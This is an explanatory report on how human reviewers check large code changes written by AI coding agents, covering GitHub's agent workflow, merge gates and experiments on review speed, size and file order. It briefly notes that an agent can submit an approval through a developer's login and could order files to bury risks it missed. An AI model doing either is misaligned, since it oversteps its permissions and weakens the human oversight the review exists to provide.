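# Human review of large change sets written by AI agents

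## How an agent's changes reach a human reviewer

Code review is the practice of having a second person read a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. On platforms such as GitHub, where many teams keep their code, the author submits the edits, a colleague reads them, and the platform records the colleague's decision. Until recently the author was nearly always a person, but now it may be a coding agent, an AI system that takes a task in ordinary language, edits files and runs commands on its own, and hands over finished code, often a lot of it. Many teams still require a person to approve that code before it goes in, and this approval is the last check. The reviewer may actually examine the code or may rubber-stamp it, which means approving it without an examination that could have changed the decision.

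The large AI developers report that AI already writes most of their new code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 22 April 2026 that the share at Google was 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025, and that Google says human developers review the code afterwards. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI of shares of 75% or more. All of these figures are self-reported and describe a few unusual companies. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed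 in 2025.

Google could reach a 75% share without producing more code than before. There is evidence from other sources that reviewers face more work. For example, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Half of them said that developers had been opening at least 25% more pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) since adopting AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the 45% figure deserves some caution.

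### From instruction to merge

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is a good example because GitHub publicly documents each step. Suppose a developer notices that a booking form accepts 30 February as a date. She describes the fault in an issue, GitHub's name for an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks, and assigns the issue to the agent as she might to a colleague.

The agent works in its own temporary environment, separate from the developer's copy of the code. It makes its changes on a branch, a separate line of edits that leaves the main version alone. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can explore the code, change files, and run the project's tests and linters, which are programs that flag likely mistakes. A session lasts at most 59 minutes. GitHub lets the agent push edits only to that branch and does not let it approve or merge a pull request.

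Before finishing and showing its work to anyone else, the agent runs automatic checks for security faults, passwords and keys left in the code, and outside packages with known vulnerabilities. Copilot code review, a separate AI reviewer, also reviews the changes, and the agent tries to fix any problems that turn up.

The reviewer then receives a change set, which is all the edits submitted together for one decision to accept or refuse. People read it as a diff, a line-by-line display of what the change set adds and removes. A pull request combines the change set with a description, a discussion and a decision. The developer can tell the agent to open a pull request immediately. GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent* explains that she can instead read the diff first and send the agent back for another attempt. She can also discard the work.

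If the repository requires approvals, someone other than the person who asked the agent for the code has to review it, because GitHub does not count the requester's approval. The reviewer can approve, request changes, or comment without doing either (GitHub, *Pull request reviews*). A comment that mentions the agent by name starts a new session, and the agent pushes revised code to the same branch, which can happen several times.

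Merging makes the change set part of the main code, and the conditions that must hold first are called the merge gate. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the usual conditions: a set number of approvals from people with write access, and a set of passing checks, mostly test runs. But a check with the status "skipped" counts as passed, and administrators can bypass the rules unless someone has extended the rules to them. An approval still counts after the author pushes new code, unless the team has turned on a setting that cancels it.

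Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's reviewer submit approvals that count toward the number a pull request requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default. If an administrator turns it on in a repository that requires one approval, the AI reviewer can meet that requirement without any human approval.

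If a mistake gets through review, developers can undo the merged change with a later one, called a revert. On GitHub, a revert is a new pull request that someone opens with a button. It restores the earlier code but does not recover data that the faulty code leaked or corrupted while it was running. Researchers often count reverts as a rough sign of defects. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) do so in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, but warn that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The share of reverts also shrinks when the total number of pull requests grows, regardless of quality.

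With the cloud agent, the human decision comes at the end. A developer who uses an AI assistant inside her editor sees each edit as it appears and can stop it halfway. With the cloud agent, she can assign the booking form and several other tasks, go to a meeting, and come back to finished code. GitHub presents this as an advantage, with some justification, because decisions made in a live editor session are lost unless someone saves them, whereas the cloud agent leaves commits and session logs that a reviewer can open. But if the agent misreads the task early on, nobody is watching to correct it. The reviewer sees the mistake only after the agent has built the rest of the change set on top of it, and has to work out from the diff what the agent was trying to do.

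The developer still has some control before the agent writes any code. She can have it research the existing code and draft a plan, and she can reject the plan. But the merge gate checks a decision about the finished change.

### What review is for

The obvious purpose of review is to find defects. A second reader may notice, for example, that a new date check rejects 29 February in leap years. In addition, He and colleagues treat review as a way to pass on knowledge, and GitHub's documentation pairs the two purposes. Someone who has read a colleague's change knows that part of the program and can repair it when the colleague is away.

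Of the purposes of review, agents most disrupt establishing who is responsible for a change. An approval attaches a name to the change, which matters to people outside the team. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a financial software startup preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects its customers' data. The auditors expect the company to authorize, test and approve changes in a controlled way, and the startup chose GitHub approvals as its evidence. An auditor who accepts that evidence assumes that a second person examined each change.

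Ordinary code review assumes that the author understands the code and the reviewer is its second reader. When an agent writes the code, the person who requested the change may never have read it, and the reviewer may be the first human to do so. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, starts from the observation that agent-authored pull requests (those whose code an AI agent mainly wrote) may have no identifiable human who can understand, explain and maintain the change. The practitioners said they were more likely to withhold approval from such changes when they remained uncertain, and that they valued clear statements of who owned the code. The survey did not observe actual reviews.

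One response is to stop asking people to find defects. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) proposes replacing human approval with a structured sign-off by agents, consisting of test coverage, security scans, style reports and a trace of the agent's reasoning. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must bear legal accountability. He argues that agents would also help newcomers learn by giving them feedback sooner.

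The proposal deserves serious consideration for finding defects, where the comparison is with a busy colleague rather than an ideal reader. It is weaker for sharing knowledge, because quick feedback helps the newcomer who receives it but doesn't teach anyone else on the team what the new code does. A manager can also easily sign off on a change without reading it, which settles who will answer for a failure but does nothing to prevent one.

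### Three tests of a meaningful review

A review is meaningful, rather than a rubber stamp, only if the reviewer has enough time for the size of the change, knows enough to judge it, and has the authority to reject it. The reviewer must also have sometimes rejected changes because of what they contained.

A recorded approval does not show that a person read or understood the changes. Manji points out that an approval on GitHub consists of an account, a revision, a state and a time. It does not record how long the review took or how well the reviewer understood the changes, and it looks the same whether or not the reviewer was free to say no. GitHub accurately describes the diff it stores at that moment as the set of changes the reviewer approved, but the reviewer may have read far fewer. The account does not prove that a person gave the approval either, because an agent can submit one through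 a developer's login.

Other records help mainly with timing. Timestamps can show that a review was too short, but not that it was long enough. If an agent first pushes a 900-line change at 10:00 and a colleague approves it at 10:02, the colleague had to cover more than seven lines of code a second, which is too fast for anyone to have read it. If the approval comes at 16:00 instead, the six hours may include an hour of careful reading or none at all, since pull requests spend much of their time waiting.

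A short interval before a merge does not necessarily mean the review was hasty. Manji gives the history of a typical pull request at the startup, with 922 changed lines. A script brought the branch up to date with the main code, a reviewer approved that final revision, the required check passed, and the merge followed 0.7 minutes later. The reviewer may have read the code on an earlier revision and only renewed the approval. One of the startup's engineers put the effort of renewing an approval on an unchanged diff at "close to zero". The fair measure of review time therefore runs from the first appearance of the code to its last approval. A study at Cisco tried to measure something separate, how many lines a person can usefully read in an hour.

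The records contain much less evidence of the approver's knowledge. A team can look up whether the approver has worked on the same files before. It can also require approval from a code owner, the person or team designated for that part of the program. Written comments are better evidence, so He and colleagues separate substantive reviews, which contain at least one comment written by a human, from silent approvals, which contain none. But maintainers may inspect a pull request without leaving a trace, as Duma and colleagues (2026) note in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. Comments don't always show understanding either. In the same study, 26% of human review comments on agent-authored pull requests were commands steering an agent, against under 2% on human-authored ones, and telling an agent to try again takes less understanding than explaining what is wrong.

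The remaining way to find out whether reviewers understood a change is to ask them. Only 26% of the respondents in Kerner's survey were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. One of the startup's two reviewers told Manji, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." People can be wrong about their own understanding, and a reviewer has reason to overstate it when a manager is asking. Bodkin and colleagues hold that approving AI-written output without understanding it is meaningless. That seems too strong if the only purpose is to record who is responsible, but about right for the other two purposes.

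Whether a reviewer could refuse a change depends on the merge gate. Its settings can be inspected, though Manji notes that GitHub shows only the current ones, not those in force when an old change was merged. The power to refuse is also weaker than it looks, because on GitHub anyone with write access can dismiss a request for changes if the reviewer who made it is unavailable.

Reviewers at Manji's startup requested changes on 18 of 344 pull requests (5.2%) after the team began enforcing its approval rule, compared with 12 of 442 (2.7%) before. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that after firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

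When a reviewer rejects a change because the tests failed or someone else had already fixed the bug, the rejection is not a judgment of the change's contents and should be counted separately. The rejection rate is also hard to interpret alone because it depends on both how many bad changes arrive and how carefully reviewers check them. A 5% rate could mean good agents and careful reviewers, or poor agents and careless ones. If a reviewer has approved several hundred agent-written changes and never rejected one over its contents, there is no evidence that anything in the next one would change the reviewer's decision.

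## The Cisco study of review size and speed

The usual advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time comes mainly from one study. SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, ran it at Cisco Systems over ten months, ending in May 2006. During the study, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing product, before the change went into the shared code. SmartBear collected data on 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines.

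People now apply the same limits to code written with AI. *We 3.5x’d Our Pull Requests with AI* is by a practitioner whose team's average pull request had grown from 232 to 817 lines. It uses a chart of defect density (defects found per thousand lines) to argue that reviewers are catching less. If the limits are sound, nobody can properly examine an 817-line change in one sitting. The evidence for the exact numbers is weaker than their popularity suggests, but the basic advice to read slowly holds up.

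### How SmartBear counted lines, hours and defects

Cisco's developers reviewed code in SmartBear's own tool, Code Collaborator, and a trigger on the server stopped anyone from checking in unreviewed code. SmartBear's article in AgileConnection, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, describes the procedure. Reviewers saw the old and new code side by side on a web page and clicked on a line to comment or to log a defect with its severity and type. The author fixed the defects and uploaded the files again, and the review ended only when every reviewer agreed that no defects remained. SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the developers held no meetings and worked on production code.

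The tool automatically recorded the lines of code, person-hours and number of defects. The reviews averaged 1,280 lines, more than three times the maximum that SmartBear later recommended, so a few very large change sets probably account for much of the 3.2 million lines.

The logged defects turned out to be unreliable. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post based on SmartBear's full chapter about the study, explains that the analysts instead read the discussions from 300 of the 2,500 reviews, chosen at random. They counted a defect whenever a review led to a code change that would not have happened otherwise.

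This way of counting defects is a sensible measure of what a review contributed, but it covers much more than bugs. If a reviewer asked for a clearer variable name and got it, that counted as a defect. *Modern Code Review*, an online textbook chapter, cites later research at Microsoft, Google and open-source projects in which only 14% to 25% of review comments pointed out functional defects. Roughly 75% of the issues that reviewers got fixed concerned how easy the code was to read and maintain. If Cisco's reviewers behaved similarly, most of the defects in the study were of this milder kind, and the results are weaker evidence of how well review catches faults that would hurt a user.

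### What SmartBear recommended

SmartBear measured the effectiveness of a review by its defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines of code. The average was 32. Reviewers found no defects in 61% of the reviews, and in the others the density ranged evenly from 10 to 130.

Reviews of fewer than 200 lines had relatively high defect densities, often several times the average. SmartBear therefore called 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. Few reviewers would have found these limits restrictive at the time. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) collects earlier measurements of median change size: 24 lines at Google, 32 in Linux, 78 in Chrome and 20 in pull requests across many GitHub repositories.

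SmartBear's second recommendation concerned review rate, the number of changed lines a person reads per hour. Reviewers who went slower than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average. Above 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. SmartBear concluded that rates under 300 were best, rates under 500 were still good, and anyone going faster than 1,000 was probably not looking at the code. Reviewers set very different paces, sometimes even on the same code, and the analysts found no correlation between a reviewer's pace and the size of the change.

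The third recommendation was to stop after 60 minutes, or 90 at most. In its summary, SmartBear derived this from the first two recommendations, reasoning that if nobody should review more than 400 lines at once, or faster than 400 lines an hour, nobody should review for more than an hour. But 400 lines an hour is the fastest acceptable pace, so an hour is the shortest time anyone should spend on 400 lines, not the longest. A reviewer who kept to 300 lines an hour would need 80 minutes. The limit may still be right. The blogger reports that the full chapter describes a sharp drop in effectiveness after about an hour, and SmartBear also cited other research in which concentration faded after 60 to 90 minutes.

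The fourth recommendation was that authors annotate their changes before review. In about 15% of the reviews, authors had added comments explaining the change to the reviewer. Those reviews never had a defect density above 30, and most often the reviewers found no defects.

SmartBear considered two explanations. Authors might have found and fixed their own mistakes before the review, as they retraced their steps. Or their comments might have led reviewers to check only that the code did what the author said, without asking whether it should. SmartBear examined 300 annotated reviews and chose the first explanation, because it found many cases in which reviewers argued with the comments or raised questions about other parts of the code.

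The blogger preferred the second explanation and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the lines that authors had annotated, which the chapter does not report. Reviewers who argue with the comments are evidently paying attention, but they may still miss more defects than they would have without them. Careful developers may also be more likely both to annotate their changes and to write better code, in which case the comments had no effect. SmartBear's account depends on the author rereading the code, so it offers little reassurance about an explanation that an agent attaches to its own work.

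### Defects found and defects missed

Defect density is easy to confuse with defect yield, the share of the defects present that the review finds. If a 500-line change contains 20 defects and its reviewer finds ten, the density is 20 per thousand lines and the yield is 50%. If another change of the same length contains four defects and its reviewer finds them all, the density is only eight, but the yield is 100%. The first reviewer did better judged by density, despite missing half the defects.

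At Cisco, nobody knew how many defects each change contained, so SmartBear could calculate defect density but not yield. Low density in a large change might mean that a tired reviewer missed defects. It might also mean that the change had fewer defects per line to find, which is likely when it consists mostly of moved or repetitive code.

Bitpipe's *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, a blurb for a SmartBear white paper, cites "a study by Cisco" for a yield of 70–90% in reviews of up to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes, but the study did not measure yield. Such a yield may be achievable, but measuring it requires either planting a known number of defects or following the code long enough to see what reviewers missed.

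In 2006 SmartBear advised against reviews of more than 400 lines. It now makes a stronger claim on the page for its *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, that defect density "is almost zero after 400". This is hard to reconcile with the original chapter, as quoted by the blogger, in which reviewers found defects at about the same hourly rate whatever the size of the change. A reviewer who found 15 defects an hour and spent two hours on 800 lines would find 30, or nearly 38 per 1,000 lines, which is above the study's average.

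### The effect of a steady hourly rate

The hourly rate creates a deeper problem for the study's advice on size and speed. SmartBear reported that reviewers found about 15 defects an hour, and more only on the smallest changes. The number of defects found per thousand lines is the number found per hour, divided by the lines read per hour, times a thousand. If the hourly number stays at 15, the density depends entirely on the reading speed:

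- at 300 lines an hour, the density is 50;
- at 450 lines an hour, it is 33;
- at 1,000 lines an hour, it is 15.

This formula gives the study's average density, 32, at about 470 lines an hour. Slower reviewers must then have above-average densities and faster ones below-average densities. SmartBear set its speed limit of 400 to 500 lines an hour close to that rate, so the limit may come from the arithmetic and not from a point at which people stop understanding what they read.

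A similar thing can happen with size. Suppose a reviewer spends half an hour on any change and finds seven or eight defects in that time. The defect density is then about 38 per thousand lines for a 200-line change and about eight for a 1,000-line change. The density falls because the reviewer, though equally alert both times, has the same half hour to read five times as much code.

However, it is doubtful that reviewers found defects at a steady rate. SmartBear's evidence was that 94% of the reviews had a rate below 20 defects an hour regardless of size. But the rate was zero in 61% of the reviews, so this establishes a ceiling but is weak evidence that the rate was constant. The reported findings also conflict. If reviewers found defects at a constant rate, and their reading speed did not depend on the size of the change, defect density should not have fallen with size.

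Chance may partly explain why small changes show the highest defect densities. One defect in a ten-line change gives a density of 100 per thousand lines, while a 1,000-line change needs a hundred defects to reach the same figure. A chart of individual reviews will therefore show its most extreme values among small changes, even if reviewers are equally good at every size. Fatigue may also contribute. *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* (2020) interprets the study differently, saying that the number of defects found per hour starts to fall once a change exceeds 300 lines. If that is correct, reviewers did get worse on large changes, but the chapter itself described the rate as "constant across all the reviews regardless of external factors".

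*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites two other studies, one by dos Santos and Nunes and one by Baum and colleagues, that found larger changes get worse reviews. It also notes that there is little numerical guidance on change size. Under Google's guidelines for its engineers, 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large. In an earlier survey, one respondent's limit was 50 lines.

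However, *Does Order Matter?* (2026) finds that very small pull requests were not necessarily the least likely to contain latent bugs, which stay hidden during review. This may be because a fragment gives the reviewer too little context. The paper recommends treating size as an early sign of trouble and not setting a universal ideal size.

If the steady rate holds, nothing special happens at 400 lines, and a reviewer who spends two separate hours on an 800-line change from an agent should find about as much as one who reviews two 400-line changes. The danger is that people won't spend that long on it.

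### Formal inspections

SmartBear had a commercial interest in the results. Its strongest claim was that reviewers using Code Collaborator found defects seven times faster than the average in four studies of traditional review. Nobody at Cisco reviewed the same code by the traditional method as a control, so the comparison is close to worthless. The consultant Jack Ganssle, reviewing SmartBear's free book on code review, wrote that it kept the sales material to the last chapter. The advice to read less code, more slowly, is not an obvious sales pitch either. The commercial interest matters most for the claim that a light review in a web tool is as good as a formal one.

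The traditional method began at IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes an inspection by a team of about four: a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. Each member first studies the material alone. The team then meets to look for errors, but not to discuss solutions, while one member paraphrases the material piece by piece, covering all of the logic at least once. For systems code, such as operating system code, Fagan gave rates of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. He also advised limiting sessions to two hours, because a team's ability to find errors usually declined after that and recovered after a different activity.

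Fagan came much closer to measuring a yield. In 1975 two programmers at the insurance company Aetna wrote a business program of 4,439 statements, and teams of three to five people inspected the design and then the code. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing before the acceptance test found eight more per thousand, and neither the acceptance test nor six months of use turned up any others. The inspections had therefore found 82% of the known errors.

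The 82% is still an upper estimate, since there may have been errors that nobody triggered in six months. It also covers both inspections, so the code inspection alone must have found less. The figure comes from one small program, in a paper that promoted IBM's own method. The inspectors prepared the code at 709 statements an hour and inspected it at 539, faster than SmartBear's limit, although Fagan left out comment lines and SmartBear may not have. Over both stages, each person covered about 306 statements an hour, and several people did so independently before comparing notes. A modern pull request usually gets much less review. According to *Modern Code Review*, more than 75% of changes at Google have a single reviewer.

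*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) provides better evidence on speed. It uses two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers log their own time and defects. Kemerer and Paulk found that review rate significantly affected the share of defects removed, even after controlling for developers' ability and other differences in how they worked. Using the share of defects as the outcome avoids the circular arithmetic in SmartBear's speed chart. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews found more than half of the defects.

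The developers in these reviews were checking their own programs. They knew what the code was for, which the reviewer of an agent's pull request may not, although a second person can notice mistakes that the author misses. If developers reading their own code at 200 lines an hour found somewhat more than half of its defects, a yield of 70–90% from a colleague reading twice as fast looks optimistic.

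Other organizations set their limits by tracking code after inspection. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) compares several hundred inspections with the results of later testing, relates effort per thousand lines to the effectiveness of the inspection, and uses that relationship to recommend a pace. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, checked NASA's rules of thumb against its projects and updated them. A team could use its own records to set a limit for agent-written code in the same way, provided it traces later faults back to the changes that introduced them.

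### A claim about 212,687 pull requests

More recent support for the 200 to 400 line rule supposedly comes from a much larger dataset. *Modern Code Review* reports that reviewers in a study of 212,687 pull requests from 82 open-source projects detected 66% to 75% of all defects in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. It attributes the finding to *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale*, by Mariotto, Adriano, Eichhorn and colleagues (2025).

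Even taken at face value, this figure describes where reviewers found defects. It is not a yield, because it leaves out the defects they missed. Suppose reviewers find 1,000 defects, 700 of them in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. If those pull requests contained 7,000 defects, the reviewers caught only 10% of them. The share also depends on how much code arrives in changes of that size. If 70% of all changed lines are in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines, reviewers who are equally good at every size will find about 70% of their defects there.

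The original gives little reason to accept the claim even in this weaker form, because its abstract describes a different kind of study. Mariotto and colleagues had a language model score the quality of the 212,687 pull requests against six software engineering competencies, without training it on examples first. They then compared six language models as writers of pull request descriptions, and asked 38 software professionals to assess the descriptions. The abstract doesn't mention defect counts or any effect of size on finding defects. The percentages may come from somewhere else, and until someone traces them they should not count as independent support for SmartBear's limits.

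### How long 2,000 lines take

At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need five hours to read an agent's pull request with 2,000 changed lines. That means five 60-minute sessions, or four if some run to 90 minutes, and most of a working day once breaks are included. The table gives the time at other rates and how much of the change a reviewer would cover in 20 minutes.

| Pace | Lines per hour | Time for 2,000 lines | Lines covered in 20 minutes |
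|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBear's upper limit | 500 | 4 hours | 167 |
| The pace in the example | 400 | 5 hours | 133 |
| SmartBear's pace for best results | 300 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 100 |
| Developers checking their own programs | 200 | 10 hours | 67 |
| IBM inspection of systems code, preparation and meeting together | 68 | 29 hours 20 minutes | 23 |

If the reviewer approves the whole 2,000-line change after 20 minutes, the implied rate is 6,000 lines an hour. This is 15 times the example's pace of 400 lines an hour and six times the speed at which SmartBear concluded that a reviewer was probably not reading. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would cover about 7% of the change in 20 minutes. At 15 defects an hour, that reviewer would find about five in that time, compared with about 75 in the five hours needed to read the whole change, if it contained that many.

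Those figures come from code that people wrote, mostly decades ago, so they aren't a reliable guide to the number of defects in an agent's work. An agent that has already run the tests will have removed some of the easy ones.

Line count is also a crude measure of review effort. *Modern Code Review* gives the example of a well-documented 400-line interface, which may take less work to review than a 50-line change to a complicated parallel algorithm. If 1,700 of the 2,000 lines were generated test data or the same renaming repeated in every file, the remaining 300 would take a manageable 45 minutes at 400 lines an hour. But somebody would first have to establish that the 1,700 lines are harmless, and reading an agent's description of them is a poor substitute for looking at them.

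A reviewer who approves 2,000 lines in 20 minutes can't have read the whole change carefully, but that does not prove negligence. The reviewer may have read the 130 lines that mattered most and trusted the tests for the rest. The value of the approval depends on which lines the reviewer picked. If the reviewer started at the top and stopped when time ran out, the order of files in the diff determined which lines were read.

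## Experiments on file order and on splitting a change

The Cisco study could not measure what share of the defects reviewers missed. Other researchers have measured this by planting defects in a change and counting how many each reviewer reports. They have used the method to test whether reordering a change's files or splitting the change makes it easier to review.

### The first file and the last

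GitHub and many other review tools list the files in a pull request alphabetically, so Controller.java always appears above Model.java. Many reviewers follow this order. Bacchelli (2022) reports that in an earlier study, reviewers began with the first file in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves between files went to the next one down.

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) started with 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. About one in eight (26,685) had a review comment from a human. Files near the bottom of the list received fewer comments than files near the top. The correlation was modest (−0.20, where −1 would mean that comments always fell with position), but it remained after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test.

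A reviewer who sees the same problem in five files may comment only on the first, which would leave later files with fewer comments even if the reviewer's attention had not dropped. One of the researchers checked 100 pull requests and found this in eight. Files with fewer comments may also just have fewer faults, so the researchers ran an experiment as well.

The researchers wrote a change of five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and planted one defect in the first file and an unrelated one in the last. For about half of the 106 participants, they swapped the two files, renaming them so that the order still looked alphabetical. They told participants to review as they normally would and did not mention the defects.

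One defect was that customers at membership level 2 got no discount, although according to a comment in the code, levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off. The other was a missing "break", the instruction that stops a Java program from continuing into the next case in a list. Without it, the program multiplied the shipping cost for a British address by 1.27 and then doubled the result.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
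|---|---|---|
| Discount that skips level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report the first result as 64% lower odds of finding the discount error. Odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who missed it, and they fell from about 1.5 to 0.56. The probability of finding it fell by less, from 61% to 36%. *Does Order Matter?* confuses odds with probability when it describes bugs in the first file as 64% more likely to be detected. The gap for the missing break was only nine percentage points, which could be due to chance.

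The participants' explanations suggest why the results differed for the two defects. Someone who missed the discount error wrote, "I didn't read the JavaDoc carefully enough", meaning the comment that described the rule. Someone who found the missing break wrote, "I am accustomed to looking for break statements on every switch expression." Fregnan and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which is that a reader can recognize a missing break by its shape but must compare what the code does with what it should do to find the discount error. If it is right, position matters most for the defects that most need human reviewers, because linters can catch many errors that have a recognizable shape.

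Participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Although file position affected their work, 73% denied that it had influenced whether they found the discount error.

Everyday review is probably worse than these results suggest. The researchers excluded anyone who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the task, which is sensible in an experiment but removes the people who were rubber-stamping. The change was only about 250 lines long, well within SmartBear's recommended limits. The effect may be stronger in a change with 40 files, but the experiment didn't test this because the researchers kept the task short to stop people giving up.

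Trying a better order takes little effort. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that tools show the most critical files first, or that authors tell reviewers where to start. In *Breaking the Alphabet*, a study by Rahman and Codabux, 66% of reviewers wanted to be able to customize the order. Harness, a company that sells code hosting and delivery tools, groups the edits in a pull request by risk instead of by file, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). However, someone has to judge what is critical. If the agent that wrote the code also chooses the order, it is likely to put any risk it failed to notice at the bottom.

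### Working memory and the size of a change

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, review one small change and two larger ones from an open-source text editor. The researchers added defects to all three. The last column below is the number of lines shown divided by the average review time.

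| Change | Lines shown | Defects present | Average share found | Average time | Implied lines per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 59% | 8.5 minutes | 220 |
| Large, mostly restructuring | 490 | 9 | 35% | 24 minutes | 1,230 |
| Large, new search feature | 233 | 10 | 35% | 27 minutes | 520 |

These defect yields are far below the 70–90% advertised for reviews of up to 400 lines. In Fregnan's experiment, participants found 48% of the defects. The reviewers in both experiments did not know the code, which must have lowered the yield. But a person reviewing an agent's work in an unfamiliar part of a program is in much the same position.

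The three changes contained different defects, so those in the small change may have been easier to find. To make a fairer comparison, Baum and colleagues planted the same type of error, a pair of swapped arguments, in both the small change and the restructuring. In the small change, 38 of 50 reviewers (76%) found it. The restructuring contained two such errors, and when it was the first large change reviewed, 36% of reviewers found one and 32% found the other.

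It is less certain why reviewers did worse on the larger changes. They may have had too much to keep in mind or chosen to make less effort. The table is compatible with the second reason, since people spent far less time per line on the large changes, and review time predicted the number of defects found better than anything else the researchers measured. But participants were slower on the small change partly because they were still getting used to the program and the review tool, and much of the restructuring was moved code, which is quick to read.

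Baum and colleagues also measured working memory, the short-term storage people use while thinking, by asking participants to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Of the 50 participants, 45 took the test. Their scores had almost no correlation with the number of ordinary defects they found, but a modest one (0.24) with the number of delocalized defects. A reader can see a delocalized defect only, or much more easily, by combining two or more parts of the code. In the swapped-arguments defect, for example, a method expected a column's old position followed by its new one, but a call in another file passed the new position first, and each line looks reasonable alone.

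The researchers theorized that reviewers would do better if the tool showed related edits next to each other and gave them information before they needed it. They tested this by arranging the large changes in the best or worst order according to the theory. When the edits to each file stayed together, reviewers found a median of 8.7 defects an hour in the better order and 5.5 in the worse one, but only 18 people made that comparison and the difference could be chance. When the order ignored file boundaries, the median was higher for the supposedly better order, but the average was slightly higher for the worse one. One participant called the worse order "pure code chaos", so some reviewers can notice a bad arrangement, but the experiment had too few participants to show that it makes them miss more defects.

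Of the 92 people who submitted the small review, 50 finished all three. Those who dropped out had done worse on the small one and had less practice at reviewing, so the 35% yield comes from the stronger reviewers. An employee who finds a review too tiring can approve the change without finishing the review, whereas these volunteers could quit.

### Separating unrelated edits

Even with a better file order, the reviewer still has to make one decision about the whole change set. The alternative is to split it, which is easiest when it combines several unrelated jobs. Tao and Kim (2015), in *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, read 453 changes from four open-source projects and found that 17% dealt with more than one issue. They wrote a program that groups two changed lines together if both only alter formatting, if one depends on the other, or if they make the same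 kind of edit. The program divided 54 of 78 mixed changes (69%) exactly as three human judges had.

The program can expose an error that would be easy to miss in a larger diff. In one change to Ant, a tool for building software, a developer renamed a parameter but left the old name in the line that used it, so the value callers passed in no longer had any effect. The code passed its tests, and the developer found and corrected the mistake soon afterwards. The program put the renamed parameter in its own group, away from the edits the developer had described, and Tao and Kim noticed that it looked wrong.

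Tao and Kim then asked 18 students to answer questions about 12 mixed changes, half split by the program and half shown file by file. The students averaged 9.4 on the split changes and 7.9 on the others. They took slightly longer on the split changes, 41 minutes against 36, but that difference could be chance. This is good evidence that separating unrelated edits helps people understand them, but the questions were mostly about what a change did and why, and only a few were about finding mistakes. Tao and Kim also used only changes that their program had split well. *Helping developers help themselves*, by Barnett, Bird and colleagues, describes a similar tool called ClusterChanges, and developers who tried it found the grouping helpful.

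*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on whether splitting a change helps reviewers catch defects. The 28 participants, 12 professional developers and 16 students, all reviewed the same edits to a small arcade game. The edits were a refactoring (a restructuring meant to leave the program's behavior unchanged) and new behavior for one of the enemies. They came to about 100 lines in seven files and included three planted defects. Half of the participants received the edits in one pull request, and the other half received them in two.

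| Result | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of 42 possible | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Splitting did not raise the number of defects found. Reviewers found slightly more in the mixed version, but that difference could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in time and suggestions. Both groups understood the purpose of the change equally well. Only the difference in false alarms, where a reviewer reported a fault in sound code, was statistically significant. That result is fragile because it rests on seven comments in total and the researchers did not correct for running several tests.

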